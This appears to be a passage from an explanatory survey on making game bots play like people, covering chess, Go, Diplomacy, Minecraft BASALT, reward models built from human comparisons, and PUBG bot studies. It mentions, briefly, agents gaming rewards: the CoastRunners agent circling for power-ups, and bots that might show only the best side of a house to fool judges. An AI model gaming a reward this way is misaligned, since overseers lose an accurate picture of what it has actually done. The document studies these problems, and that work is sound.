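In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates promising continuations and concentrates on those that turn out well. A setting called c_puct determines how strongly the human policy guides the search. As with λ, a higher value keeps the bot closer to the human policy and gives the search results less influence. The two settings are not exactly equivalent, because this search approximately solves a version of the problem with the divergence measured in the opposite direction.

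The researchers added search, with 50 simulations per move, to the Maia network for 1900-rated players and to a Go network trained on professional games. They measured how many human moves each version predicted, then had it play 1,000 games against the same network without search.

| c_puct | Chess moves matched | Chess win rate | Go moves matched | Go win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
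| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

With search, lowering the setting to 2 increased both strength and resemblance to human play. Lowering it further increased strength but reduced resemblance. Even at 1, the bot with search matched more human moves than the network without search and beat that network more than 90% of the time.

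The gains in accuracy are small, about one point in chess and less in Go, but the standard errors are only about 0.1 points. The win rates measure improvement over a network, not performance against people. Allie's games on Lichess later provided evidence of how a similar method performs against people.

Search improved accuracy less when the target players were weaker. For 1100-rated players, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 51.3% at a setting of 5 but fell to 50.8% at 2 and 47.4% at 0.5. Search also helped more in longer games. For 1900-rated players, it raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games and by 2.2 in games that started with 15 minutes and added 15 seconds per move. Both patterns suggest that search helps most when the target players plan ahead themselves and have time to do it.

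### Predicting the strongest players

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combines human prediction and search differently. It takes the 16 most likely moves according to a smaller version of Maia-3, evaluates them with Stockfish, and learns from human games how much those evaluations should change the moves' probabilities. It can also use 32 numbers that describe a particular player's style.

| Players' rating | Moves matched, Maia-3 | Moves matched, Matilda with style |
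|---|---|---|
| 2500–2600 | 62.4% | 62.5% |
| 2800–2900 | 60.8% | 62.3% |
| 2900–3000 | 59.8% | 64.1% |
| Above 3000 | 61.1% | 68.4% |

Engine evaluations account for most of the gain. Without them, a version trained on the same data had an average log loss on human moves only about 0.5% lower than Maia-3's at these high ratings. The evaluations helped most where Maia-3's first choice was a tactical mistake that the human player had avoided.

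Carlson's study can't show that search becomes useful at a rating of about 2800. Carlson supplied engine evaluations for all positions with players above 2800, but below that only for positions from slower games, so search could not have helped with most of the lower-rated positions. Jacob and colleagues had also already found gains from search at 1500 and 1900.

The study also shows that human data can be hard to find at the highest ratings. Accounts labelled as bots or flagged for breaking Lichess's rules made up 76% to 98% of the data above 3000 before Carlson removed them. Without that filtering, a bot at that level would have been trained or tested largely on games played by other programs.

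The comparison is cleaner in Go because Carlson had search results for both amateurs and professionals. The starting point was a network for the program KataGo that predicts human moves at a given rank. Adding search barely changed the log loss for amateur games, but reduced it by 1.8% for professional games from 2014–15 and by 2.2% for those from 2025. The earlier games mostly predate the strong Go programs that professionals now study, so players memorising computer moves is unlikely to explain the gain.

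### When the two targets conflict

A network trained only on human moves often plays worse than the strong players it learned from. It learns which moves look natural to them, but not the calculation they use to reject a natural move that loses. Jacob and colleagues estimate that the Maia network for 1900-rated players is hundreds of rating points weaker than those players. When they added search to the network, the setting that best predicted the players' moves scored 88% against the network alone, which corresponds to a lead of about 350 points. Search was probably restoring strength that the players had and the network lacked, so playing well did not conflict with playing like a human.

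Strength and resemblance conflict once the bot is as strong as the people it should resemble. More search then removes mistakes those people would make and finds moves they would miss. A perfect imitation of 1100-rated players would perform at 1100, so making it win more would make it a worse imitation. At the highest levels of strength, Jacob and colleagues found that KataGo, which learned from its own games, matched only 35% to 43% of professional moves, depending on the size of its network, while the network trained on professional games matched 57.8%.

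The target player therefore largely determines how strong a bot can get before it stops resembling people. A sparring partner for experts can use a lot of search, while a beginner's opponent can use very little.

### Why Diplomacy rewards resemblance

Chess and Go have two players with opposite interests. In such games, a bot that plays perfectly cannot be beaten on average, however its opponent plays, so it doesn't need to understand human habits. In Diplomacy, by contrast, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and the first to control 18 of its 34 supply centres wins. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, and nobody is likely to win without such help.

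In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) used a dataset of more than 150,000 human games to train a bot for the version of Diplomacy in which players cannot talk. Players of this version have to infer from one another's moves who will cooperate, which makes shared habits valuable.

For example, suppose two allies must each choose, without talking, whether to attack in the north or the south, and they succeed only if they choose the same place. People attack in the north 90% of the time. A bot trained against copies of itself may settle on the south, where it succeeds every time with another copy but only 10% of the time with a human ally.

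DORA is a bot that learned Diplomacy entirely by playing itself. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) reports that it was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the full game, a single DORA did no better than average against six bots trained on human data, while one of those bots lost badly against six DORAs. Jacob and colleagues found that DORA predicted only 29.1% of the orders people gave.

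Their own bot first lists up to 30 likely actions for each player, using a network trained on human games. It then simulates the turn many times, shifting each player's choices towards those that do well against the others' choices, with a penalty for straying from the human policy. The bot therefore models people as pursuing their own interests, but in recognisably human ways.

With λ = 0.1, the bot predicted human orders about as well as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that network. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search with no penalty and predicted human orders about 6% better. A small penalty for departing from human play therefore seems to have made the bot stronger.

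The advantage was smaller in games with a mixture of eight bots. The bot with the penalty averaged 32.9% of the points and a similar bot without it averaged 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The imitation network averaged only 7.9%, so resemblance alone is not enough either. All the opponents in these tests were bots, some trained on human games. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) extended the approach from search to training, so that a bot could learn by playing itself while keeping its play close to that of humans.

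Many video games are closer to Diplomacy than to chess in this respect. A teammate bot in a shooter has to go where its partners expect it, so acting as they would is part of its competence.

### Likely moves and a human game

A bot can predict each move well and still play a game that no person would play. One reason is that people's mistakes vary. Suppose 60% of players find the right move in each of 40 positions, while the rest make many different errors. A bot that always plays the most common move will be right all 40 times, though a typical player gets 16 wrong. It matches as many human moves as any bot could, yet plays far better than the people it imitates. Jacob and colleagues think this is why the weakest Maia networks appear to outperform the players they learned from.

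Choosing moves at random according to their predicted probabilities restores the mistakes, but not necessarily the reasons behind them. Someone who has started an attack usually follows it up, but a bot that chooses afresh each turn may switch plans, even if every move is common among players at that level. Giving the network earlier moves reduces this problem, since they show which plan is under way.

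People who played Allie noticed faults of this kind. One, rated 1940, saw moves with no clear plan, and another said that a lost piece "seemed to come out of nowhere". Players also complained that Allie blundered late in the game and took a long time when only one move was reasonable. Yet Allie's move predictions were most accurate near the end of the game. This is consistent with the complaints about late blunders, because many late moves are easy to predict but a single bad one can still decide the game.

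The overall ratings were more favourable. In a survey after the games, 28.9% strongly agreed that Allie was humanlike, compared with 24.8% for Maia, and 38.6% strongly agreed that Allie was enjoyable, compared with 27.5% for Maia. Everyone knew they were playing a bot, which may have led them to look for faults. Zhang and colleagues suggest a proper Turing test as the next step.

A bot that plays convincingly like a 1500-rated player may still play nothing like a particular person with that rating. Carlson reports that in 2022 McIlroy-Young's team retrained Maia on individual players, which raised the share of their moves it matched by four to five percentage points. This took at least 5,000 games per player, and with about 1,000 the ordinary Maia was often better. A later system, Maia4All, needs only about 20 games because it starts from the most similar players it already models.

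Matilda's 32 style numbers begin to improve its predictions after about 60 of a new player's moves, or roughly two games, but only slightly. They reduced the log loss by 1.4% for players rated 1000 to 1250 and by 0.3% for those rated 2250 to 2500, perhaps because weaker players choose from a wider range of moves. Yet Monroe and colleagues note that another program can reliably identify players from a few of their games. Small habits that hardly affect the prediction of any one move can add up to a recognisable style, so a bot could match a person's moves almost as well as possible and still lack that person's distinctive style.

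## Describing the task in words and asking people to compare

In chess, researchers can count how often a program picks the move a person played. They have no similar count for how beautiful a waterfall is or how well a new house suits its village. But a designer can describe such a target in a sentence, and people who have read the description can usually say which of two attempts comes closer. Researchers can use these comparisons to rank finished bots or to train a bot to make attempts that people prefer.

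### Four Minecraft tasks with no score

The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 tested this idea in *Minecraft*, a game in which players explore an open world and build things from blocks. BASALT stands for Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks. For each of four tasks, the organisers supplied an English description and recordings of people doing the task, but no reward function.

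| Task | What the player has to do | Time limit in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | Find a cave without digging down from the surface, and end the attempt once inside | 3 minutes |
| Make a waterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall in the mountains, then take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes |
| Build an animal pen | Build a pen with a gate beside a village house and get at least two animals of one kind into it, without harming the village | 5 minutes |
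| Build a village house | Build a house in the style of the village without harming it, then turn slowly to show all the walls and the roof | 12 minutes |

*Minecraft* has no camera, so in 2022 the last image before the player ended the attempt counted as the picture.

In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) argue that training treats a reward function as correct in every situation, including those the designer never considered. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, for example, an agent learned to circle forever collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race. The organisers also wanted a game that does not reveal the goal. In many Atari games, bad play ends the game, so an agent that receives no reward and only seeks out new situations can still score well. In *Minecraft*, by contrast, a player can survive for hours without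 going near a cave.

Teams could use any method, including hand-written rules, as long as they did not extract hidden information from the game's software.

### From comparisons to scores

Judges read the task description, watched videos of two players attempting the task in the same world, and chose the better one or called a draw. The 2021 judges were contractors. In 2022, the organisers recruited judges through Mechanical Turk and tested their knowledge of the game (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*). Judges had to justify each choice in writing, which helped the organisers find careless answers. They removed 417 answers and kept 3,049 from 65 people.

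A rating system called TrueSkill turned the choices into scores. It keeps an estimate of each agent's skill and of how uncertain that estimate is. A win raises the winner's estimate and lowers the loser's, and the changes are larger when the estimates are uncertain. The organisers then rescaled each task's scores to

(x − μ) / max(σ, 1),

where x is an agent's TrueSkill estimate and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation across agents. Without the minimum of 1, tiny differences would become large ones on a task where every entry did about equally badly.

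The Bradley-Terry model shows the principle behind such ratings in a simple form. It gives each attempt a number r, and the probability that a judge prefers attempt A to attempt B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

Suppose three waterfalls have r = 2, 1 and 0. A judge prefers the first to the second with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, and the second to the third with the same probability. The model also predicts that a judge would prefer the first to the third with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88, even if nobody has compared them. The probabilities depend only on differences in r, so values of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same results. This is the Elo formula in other units, with one unit of r equal to about 174 rating points.

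### How the entries did against people

Three of the ten teams finished well ahead in 2021. Their average scores were 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and the next team scored 0.05, according to *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Each of the three did best on a different task, and no team made much progress on building the house.

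The winning team, KAIROS, wrote most of the steps by hand. A classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images recognised things such as caves and animals, and a network that imitated human movement took the agent to a suitable place. Obsidian, in second place, used only imitation learning, as did NotYourRL's final submission, which came third.

In 2022 teams could start from VPT, a network already trained to play *Minecraft* on about 70,000 hours of online video. The judges also compared the entries with two expert human players and an agent that acted at random.

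| Player | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| Human 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp (first) | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam (second) | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| voggite (third) | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Imitation baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
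| Random agent | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

GoUp trained networks to recognise targets such as animals and flat ground, then ran scripts that put up pillars, walls and doors. UniTeam searched the human recordings for the moment most like the present one and copied what the person did next. Voggite improved on plain imitation by giving more weight to rare but important actions, such as pouring out the water.

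KAIROS returned with a method that learned from people's comparisons of videos of its agent. It scored −0.36, slightly below the imitation baseline. KABasalt, which also aimed to learn a reward from comparisons, scored −0.38. These gaps are too small to show that using comparisons lowered the scores, and the rules allowed only ten hours of human feedback and four days of computing for all four tasks. Still, the organisers had designed the contest to encourage learning from feedback, and both times the winning team had written much of its agent's behaviour by hand.

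### Later results on the same tasks

Members of UniTeam later tested their search method on the cave task, using a classifier instead of the judges. An attempt succeeded if the agent spent more than five seconds in a cave. *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Leopold and colleagues, 2024) reports a success rate of 43% for the search method, compared with 33% for the best of three networks that the team had trained by imitation.

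By October 2026, an agent called Mirror could find caves almost as often as people. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, built it from two networks. The first learned from videos of people playing and generates a short video of what should happen next. The second learned from five hours of the agent's own play to work out which keys and mouse movements would produce that video. In another version of the agent, the second network learned from recordings of people's actions instead.

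| Task | Mirror, own play | Mirror, recorded actions | GoUp's scripts | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 82% | 91% | 36% | 95% |
| Waterfall | 36% | 45% | 36% | 100% |
| Pen | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| House | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

The test used only eleven worlds, so each nine-point difference between the two versions of Mirror amounts to one world. None of the other learning methods in the comparison built a pen or a house either.

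Ryu and colleagues counted successes by fixed criteria instead of asking people to compare videos. A waterfall counted if the agent placed the water and had the waterfall in view at the end, so it no longer had to be beautiful. Judging by GoUp's houses, this can matter a lot. Its scripts succeeded nearly as often as people by the fixed criteria, but the judges in 2022 had given its house-building 1.11, less than half of either person's score.

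Fixed criteria can still be a fair guide to progress. For *MineExplorer* (2026), people rated a *Minecraft* agent's attempts on a five-point scale, and a program checked which milestones each attempt reached. Attempts that reached every milestone had an average rating close to 4, and those that reached none averaged below 3.

### How much the judges disagreed

In 2021, 80% of comparisons were draws. In 2022, the figures were 28% for the cave, 31% for the waterfall, and 44% each for the pen and the house. Milani and colleagues note that the drop may be partly due to the switch from contractors to Mechanical Turk. A draw means that one judge preferred neither video, not that judges disagreed. Draws were probably common on the two building tasks because most entries failed at them.

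Similar agents are hard to rank even without draws. If two agents differ by 0.2 on the Bradley-Terry scale, judges prefer the better one 55% of the time, and it takes nearly 400 comparisons to bring the margin of error down to five percentage points. In *BEDD*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) released the 2022 judgements as a dataset covering 17 agents. With 136 possible pairs, each task had only about five to seven comparisons per pair on average. TrueSkill partly makes up for this by using indirect evidence, such as A beating B and B beating C, which is enough to distinguish people from bots but not to rank close rivals. Shah and colleagues thought that another round of judging in 2021 could well have reordered the top three.

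A single score can also hide strong disagreement. One bot might build a good house but move like a machine, while another moves like a person but builds only a wall. If half the judges care only about the house and half only about the movement, each bot wins half the comparisons between them. The Bradley-Terry model then gives both bots the same r, as it would if the judges couldn't tell them apart.

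### Doing the task and seeming human

The organisers therefore asked about human-likeness separately. In 2021 they gave a prize for the most human-like agent, based on a new set of comparisons, and KAIROS won that too. In 2022 the form included a question about which player was better overall and another that read "Which player seemed more human-like (rather than a bot or computer player)?"

No learning algorithm beat the human players on any of the form's questions, including that one. The waterfall task shows most clearly that an agent can succeed at a task without seeming human-like. GoUp's agent made waterfalls at a rate close to the human players', but Milani and colleagues found that it did poorly on the other questions, which covered efficient movement, choice of location, the picture and human-likeness.

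The answers are not independent, because the same judge gave them all after watching the same two videos. One judge wrote that a player "did nothing and still behaved like a bot". When people are far better at a task than any bot, failure is good evidence that a player is a bot, and a judge can decide which player is more human-like by checking which one completed the task. That method would fail against Mirror, which finds caves nearly as often as people do.

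Milani and colleagues also point out that their question does not specify which sense of "human-like" is meant, or whether the person should be a novice or an expert, so each judge had to decide.

As in the *SIMA 2* tests, a strict definition of success can penalise human habits such as hesitating at the start. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), expert players judged videos of an agent following instructions. They had to mark an attempt as a failure if it began with irrelevant actions, even if the agent then did what it was told. A bot can also do well on a question by doing nothing. Milani and colleagues expect a random agent to score badly on everything except avoiding harm to the village.

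### Turning comparisons into a reward

A ranking gives one score to each finished bot. To train a bot, researchers need a score for every new attempt, so they fit a reward model, a network that takes a recording and returns a number r. For each pair in which someone preferred recording w to recording l, training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

−log P(w preferred to l) = log(1 + exp(r_l − r_w)).

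The loss is 0.31 if the network scores the preferred recording 1 and the other 0, and 1.31 if those scores are reversed. Training therefore changes the network most where its scores contradict the judge's choice.

Researchers then train the bot with reinforcement learning, using the reward model's score for each attempt as the reward. They often add a penalty for moving away from the original policy, like the one that kept the chess and Diplomacy bots close to human play.

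A reward model can predict preferences well and still be useless for training. NotYourRL had no time to collect human comparisons in 2021, so the team generated them by rule. They ranked clips of people above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above clips of random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted over 80% of these preferences on all four tasks, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent, so the team left it out. Shah and colleagues suggest that the clips were easy to tell apart but carried too little information about the task. A classifier that separates people from bots has much the same weakness when used as a reward.

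### Tuning an agent in a commercial game

In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) followed the whole procedure in the combat game *Bleeding Edge*. At the start of a match, players run across a small island to one of three jump pads, which throw them to different parts of the main map. Human players use all three, but the researchers wanted an agent that always used the same one.

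They first trained a network to imitate 9,875 hours of human play, using only the images on the screen. In 1,000 test runs, it reached a jump pad 56% of the time. They then trained it further on 300 successful runs, 100 for each pad, which raised its success rate to 89% and spread the runs more evenly over the three pads.

Jelley and colleagues then recorded the agent and used rules to generate preferences between its runs. Runs to the chosen pad ranked above runs to another pad, which ranked above runs that reached none. Within each group, shorter runs ranked higher. They built the reward model on top of the agent's own network, which already represented the game well. Trained on about 100 comparisons, the model predicted over 90% of preferences on runs it had not seen. They estimate that a person could make that many comparisons in less than an hour.

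Finally, the agent practised for 9,600 runs, about a day of play, with the reward model scoring each one. It learned to reach the left pad consistently. When the researchers chose the right pad, it succeeded only about 40% of the time after the same amount of practice.

The problem came from the earlier training. Players start from one of four points, and of the runs that reached the right pad before this stage, only 1% had begun at the two right-hand points. In half its games, then, the agent almost never did what the reward model would have rewarded, which left almost nothing to reinforce. To solve this, Jelley and colleagues had the agent imitate the 20% of its recorded runs that the reward model scored highest before it began the practice runs. It then learned to use the right pad within the same day. Comparisons can select only among things a bot already does at least occasionally, which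 is one reason to begin with human play.

The study shows that the procedure works in a modern game, but it does not test the procedure on a vague target. Jelley and colleagues measured which pad the agent reached, which a program can check, and used no human comparisons. The rule favouring shorter runs also penalised human variety. In the toy game, a player who stopped to look at the painting would lose every comparison with one who went straight to the same door. The study did not measure whether the agent still moved like a person.

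### What judges cannot see

Judges see only the video, and a house with three walls can look finished from a single angle, so the house task ended with a tour. A bot trained on comparisons could learn to show its work from the best side, because the reward model would score that as highly as a better house.

Shah and colleagues accepted this kind of bias in a competition, where the teams aimed to please the judges. They say that in real applications, someone must check that the ratings reflect what matters. A studio would need to check with players, since they can walk round the house and see the back of it.

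Judges' beliefs about people can also mislead training. Many judges of the navigation bots took smooth movement as a sign of a person. A reward model fitted to such choices would favour smoother movement, and might even favour movement smoother than any human player's. Judges could then prefer the bot to a real person who bumps into a wall. The BASALT judges did not prefer any learned agent to the human players, but those agents were too weak to test this.

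A studio can check for this problem by including recordings of real players among the videos that judges compare. A bot that plays like a person should win about half its comparisons with these recordings on human-likeness. If it wins clearly more than half, it has learned to match judges' expectations rather than how people actually play.

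## How bots affect players, and whether players are told

Studios often assume that players will enjoy a bot more if it plays like a person. Tests with judges can't show whether this is true, because a bot can seem human to everyone who watches it and still be dull to play against. The evidence has to come from players, ideally from how much they play after meeting bots as well as from their survey answers.

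In *Bots Trained to Play Like a Human are More Fun*, Soni and Hingston (2008) tested the assumption that players prefer human-like bots. They trained neural networks to play a first-person shooter like a person, then had gamers play against these bots and a hand-coded one. In a survey, the gamers clearly preferred the trained bots. But the trained bots may also have been stronger, weaker or less repetitive than the hand-coded one, and players could have enjoyed any of those differences without noticing that the bots played like people. The result also depends on how good the single hand-coded bot was.

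Knowing that an opponent is human may also affect players. In a racing game experiment with 97 Gulf Arab women, Williams (2019) found that human opponents increased engagement and motivation compared with game characters, but did not improve finishing times. If the knowledge itself had this effect, a bot that players mistake for a person might have it too. But people can enjoy an opponent they know is a bot, as the Lichess players who rated Allie did.

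Two large field studies measured how much people played after a game's bots changed. They reached opposite results.

### Weak bots in *PUBG*

*PUBG: Battlegrounds* puts dozens of players on one map, where they fight until one player or team is left. By 2020 the game had many veterans, and newcomers were increasingly dying early without doing any damage. The studio said it added bots for this reason, according to Sheridan in *PUBG adds bots to help new players not just die immediately*. The bots' shots followed the same physics as players' shots, but the studio adjusted the bots' accuracy by range. It also used data from real players to decide what equipment the bots should pick up.

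Yang, Wang and Qiu (2026), in *Interlopers or Catalysts?*, studied 3,798 people who played the PC version between December 2019 and August 2020. They found that people played more, including with friends, after they began meeting bots.

The bots were weaker than most players, but accounts differ on how much weaker. The University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* describes them as a little worse than the average player. The online appendices to *Interlopers or Catalysts?* measure skill by the average distance from which a player eliminates opponents, since long shots are harder. The bots averaged 2.7 metres, and 92.5% of the players had averaged more than that before the bots arrived. By this measure the bots were far below average, although a bot could also have a low figure because it was designed to fight at close range.

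### How the study made its comparison

Yang and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. They could not just compare play before and after the bots arrived, because other things changed in those months, including the start of the pandemic. One group played only in matches with bots after their first such match, and the other played only in matches without bots.

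Suppose the players who met bots went from 3 minutes of play a week to 6, while the others went from 2 to 2.5. The increases are 3 minutes and 0.5 minutes, so the method's estimate of the bots' effect is the difference, 2.5 minutes a week.

With many players and weeks, the researchers made this comparison with a regression:

log(y_it) = β × B_it + controls + α_i + δ_t + error,

where y_it is how much player i played in week t, and B_it is 1 once that player has started meeting bots and 0 otherwise. The term α_i accounts for lasting differences between players, and δ_t for anything that affected everyone in a given week. The effect of the bots is β.

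The method assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without bots. In the eight weeks before players first met a bot, the share of matches they played with friends showed no separate trend, which supports the assumption. Past play also did not consistently predict who would meet bots or when.

But a player could enter the bot group only by playing a match, so everyone in it was active in the week they joined, while people in the other group might not have played at all that week. The estimated effect on the share of matches played with friends was 0.335 in the first week and between 0.076 and 0.110 in the next eight. Much of the first-week effect probably comes from how the bot group was defined. The later weeks are better evidence, although someone who has just returned to a game may keep playing for a while with or without bots.

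A new ranked mode without bots also arrived on PC at about the same time as the bots, so some people in the comparison group may have been responding to the new mode.

### How large the effect was

George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it* reports that players who met bots spent 49.3% more time in the game each week and 27.7% more time playing with friends. These percentages are hard to take literally because the reported number of matches rose by only 16.7%. Matches also became shorter, according to the appendices, so total time should have risen by less than 16.7%.

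The percentages appear to be values of β, the effect on the logarithm of play. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so researchers who want to include weeks without play often use log(y + 1). The result then depends on the unit of measurement. If someone plays for half an hour in a week instead of not at all, log(y + 1) rises by 3.4 when y is in minutes but by only 0.4 when y is in hours. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the appendices. They also report results from a Poisson model, which can include weeks with no matches, and from a method that leaves out the logarithm.

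| Weekly measure | Headline increase | Poisson model | Increase without logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | 16.7% | 78.1% | 0.25 matches |
| Time | 49.3% | – | 2.5 minutes |
| Matches with friends | 8.8% | 82.9% | 0.13 matches |
| Time with friends | 27.7% | – | 1.5 minutes |

All the methods show an increase, but the last column suggests that it was small in absolute terms. Before the bots arrived, players who later met them seem to have averaged only about three minutes a week, since most people in the sample played in only some weeks. An extra 2.5 minutes is therefore a large proportional increase, but it does not mean that regular players increased their playing time by the same proportion.

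The increase was larger for weaker players. When the researchers split players by how many opponents they had eliminated per match before the bots arrived, β for time was 0.55 in the weaker half and 0.42 in the stronger half.

Yang told George Mason University that stronger players benefit because bots keep novices in the game long enough to become worthwhile opponents. That may happen eventually, but the data cover only a few months after the bots arrived. Stronger players may also have played more just because they enjoyed easier matches.

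### Why players may have stayed

Yang and colleagues propose that players eliminated more opponents because the bots were weak, and took this as evidence of their own skill because they could not tell who was a bot. This made them feel more capable, so they played more. They also felt they could contribute to a team, which made them more willing to play with friends.

The researchers also considered the opposite possibility, that a player who knows some opponents are bots might attribute every success to the bots, gain no confidence and lose interest. Play increased overall, which suggests this was not the main response.

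The evidence for the proposed explanation is indirect because the study did not measure confidence. It used elimination distance as a stand-in for players' belief in their own ability, and assists as a stand-in for their sense of responsibility to the team. A player earns an assist by damaging an enemy whom a teammate then eliminates. Both measures increased after players started meeting bots, but weak opponents make it easier to do well whether or not a player feels more confident. The appendices include a warning that eliminating bots takes little skill, yet they also present a rise in eliminations as a sign of greater confidence.

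Yang and colleagues also interviewed ten people who had played at least ten matches with bots and at least ten without. All ten said they would be more likely to keep playing after several matches with eliminations than after several with none. Some had expected the bots to be dull and were surprised by how capable they seemed. One said that during a match "it is hard to figure out which opponents are AI players".

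Several interviewees also liked matches with bots because they knew the opposition would be easier. They used these matches to recover from a losing streak, try out weapons or relax with friends, none of which required them to mistake a bot for a person. The interviews therefore support the idea that easier matches encouraged people to play, but give less support to the idea that the bots' identity had to be hidden.

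The researchers tested other explanations. Waiting times between matches did not change significantly, and *PUBG* already had enough players to fill its matches. Shorter matches could have let people play more of them in the same amount of time, but total playing time also rose. The effect remained when the researchers excluded people who started playing after the beginning of March 2020, so an influx of new players during the pandemic does not explain it.

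### New opponents in an online racing game

The other field study examined an online racing game in which people already raced against bots that followed fixed rules. When AI-powered bots replaced the fixed-rule bots, players on average raced less and performed worse. This study also used difference-in-differences and matched similar players for comparison.

The AI-powered bots made races more competitive and more immersive. Tougher competition discouraged people from playing and held back their improvement, while greater immersion encouraged them to play and helped them race better. On average, the discouragement was stronger. Highly skilled players and those who cared most about competition responded better to the new bots.

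The increase in competition suggests that the new bots were harder to beat than the old ones, and the increase in immersion suggests that their driving was more convincing or interesting. But a player can be absorbed in a race against an opponent that is obviously a bot, so greater immersion does not mean that the new bots seemed more human. The lower average engagement therefore does not show that people dislike human-like opponents. If anything, the results suggest that bots with more convincing behaviour but no extra strength could have increased engagement.

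Players were most engaged when their opponents were about as good as they were, but performed best against weak opponents. An intermediate share of AI-powered opponents produced better results than a very low or very high one.

### What neither field study isolates

Difficulty could explain both results. People played more when *PUBG* became easier and less when the racing game became harder. Evenly matched opponents were best in the racing game, but weak bots helped in *PUBG*, perhaps because most people lose a match with dozens of competitors even when everyone is equally skilled. Adding some weak opponents gives them a better chance of success without making it certain.

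In *PUBG*, bots took places that people would otherwise have filled, while in the racing game they replaced another kind of bot. Neither study compared equally strong bots that differed in how human they seemed, or compared players who knew exactly which opponents were bots with players who did not.

A studio could measure the effects of resemblance and disclosure separately if it held the win rate constant, varied whether its bots moved like people, and told half the players which opponents were bots. To control the win rate, it could use the method from *Does Winning or Losing Change Players' Engagement in Competitive Games?*, a virtual reality experiment with 72 volunteers. Barak Ventura, Richmond and colleagues programmed an opponent to do worse than, as well as or better than the person it was playing.

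### What *PUBG* players knew

A bot's specification includes what players are told about it, because what they know affects how they interpret its behaviour. A studio can announce that a game has bots, mark the matches that include them or label each bot. It must also decide whether to tell players before, during or after a match.

Although the bots in *PUBG* were unlabelled, players knew that some matches contained them and could choose modes that allowed only people. Players usually could not identify the bots during a match, but they could afterwards from the match records. The increase in play therefore occurred in a game that hid the bots' identities only until the match ended. The study does not show how many players checked the records, or whether those who did felt less proud of their wins.

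Yang thinks some uncertainty about whether an opponent is a bot is useful, because players might value a win less if their opponent was obviously artificial. That is plausible, but a bot can be obvious because it is labelled or because it plays badly. Players might discount a win over a bot that runs into walls but still value one over a labelled bot that played well. People who play chess engines know their opponent is a program and can still be pleased to win.

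Many PUBG players objected when the bots arrived. In *PUBG Players Outraged by Introduction of Bots*, Blazewicz reports complaints that the bots defeated the purpose of a battle royale, especially when they offered no challenge. A few players complained that bots appeared out of nowhere or were already armed when they landed. Others suspected that the studio wanted to hide the game's falling popularity. The average player count in March 2020 was about half that of early 2019.

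The studio argued that the gap between veterans and newcomers had grown too wide. It put fewer bots in matches between more skilled players and none in ranked play. These limits met some objections but not the suspicion about falling player numbers, which concerned the studio's motives and was hard for players to check because the bots were unlabelled. Later play does not show that the critics were wrong, since people can play more because a game has become easier and still object to how the studio made it easier.

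### Bots in games played for cash

The clearest case of harmful concealment involved mobile games in which people paid to enter tournaments and competed for cash. Skillz created the first platform for such games in 2012, and its rival Papaya Gaming entered the market in 2019. These platforms need enough customers to match people of similar skill quickly. Papaya met this need with bots that it presented as people, according to the ruling that Tushnet (2026) summarises in *False advertising in online games leads to over $700 million award*.

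Papaya's software assigned these bots scores without having them play, compared those scores with the human player's, and gave the bots usernames and profiles. Customers saw only a name and a result, so Papaya did not need the smooth movement, believable mistakes or other qualities that researchers have tried to build into human-like bots.

Some bots filled tournaments so that play could start and finish quickly at any hour. Others, which the ruling calls "tailored" bots, had scores set to make a particular customer win or lose. Papaya could give someone on a losing streak a win to encourage them to enter again. Tailored bots played in more than 630 million tournaments, about a quarter of those Papaya hosted from 2021 to 2024. More than 7.3 million people entered tournaments where these bots were meant to let them win, and over half of all human players entered at least one where the bots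 were meant to make them lose.

*PUBG* also used bots to give struggling players some success. But Papaya's customers paid to compete, and when a bot won a prize, nobody received the money. Papaya claimed to have "no vested interest" in who won and advertised that it had awarded $6.7 billion in prizes, but it paid customers only about $2 billion.

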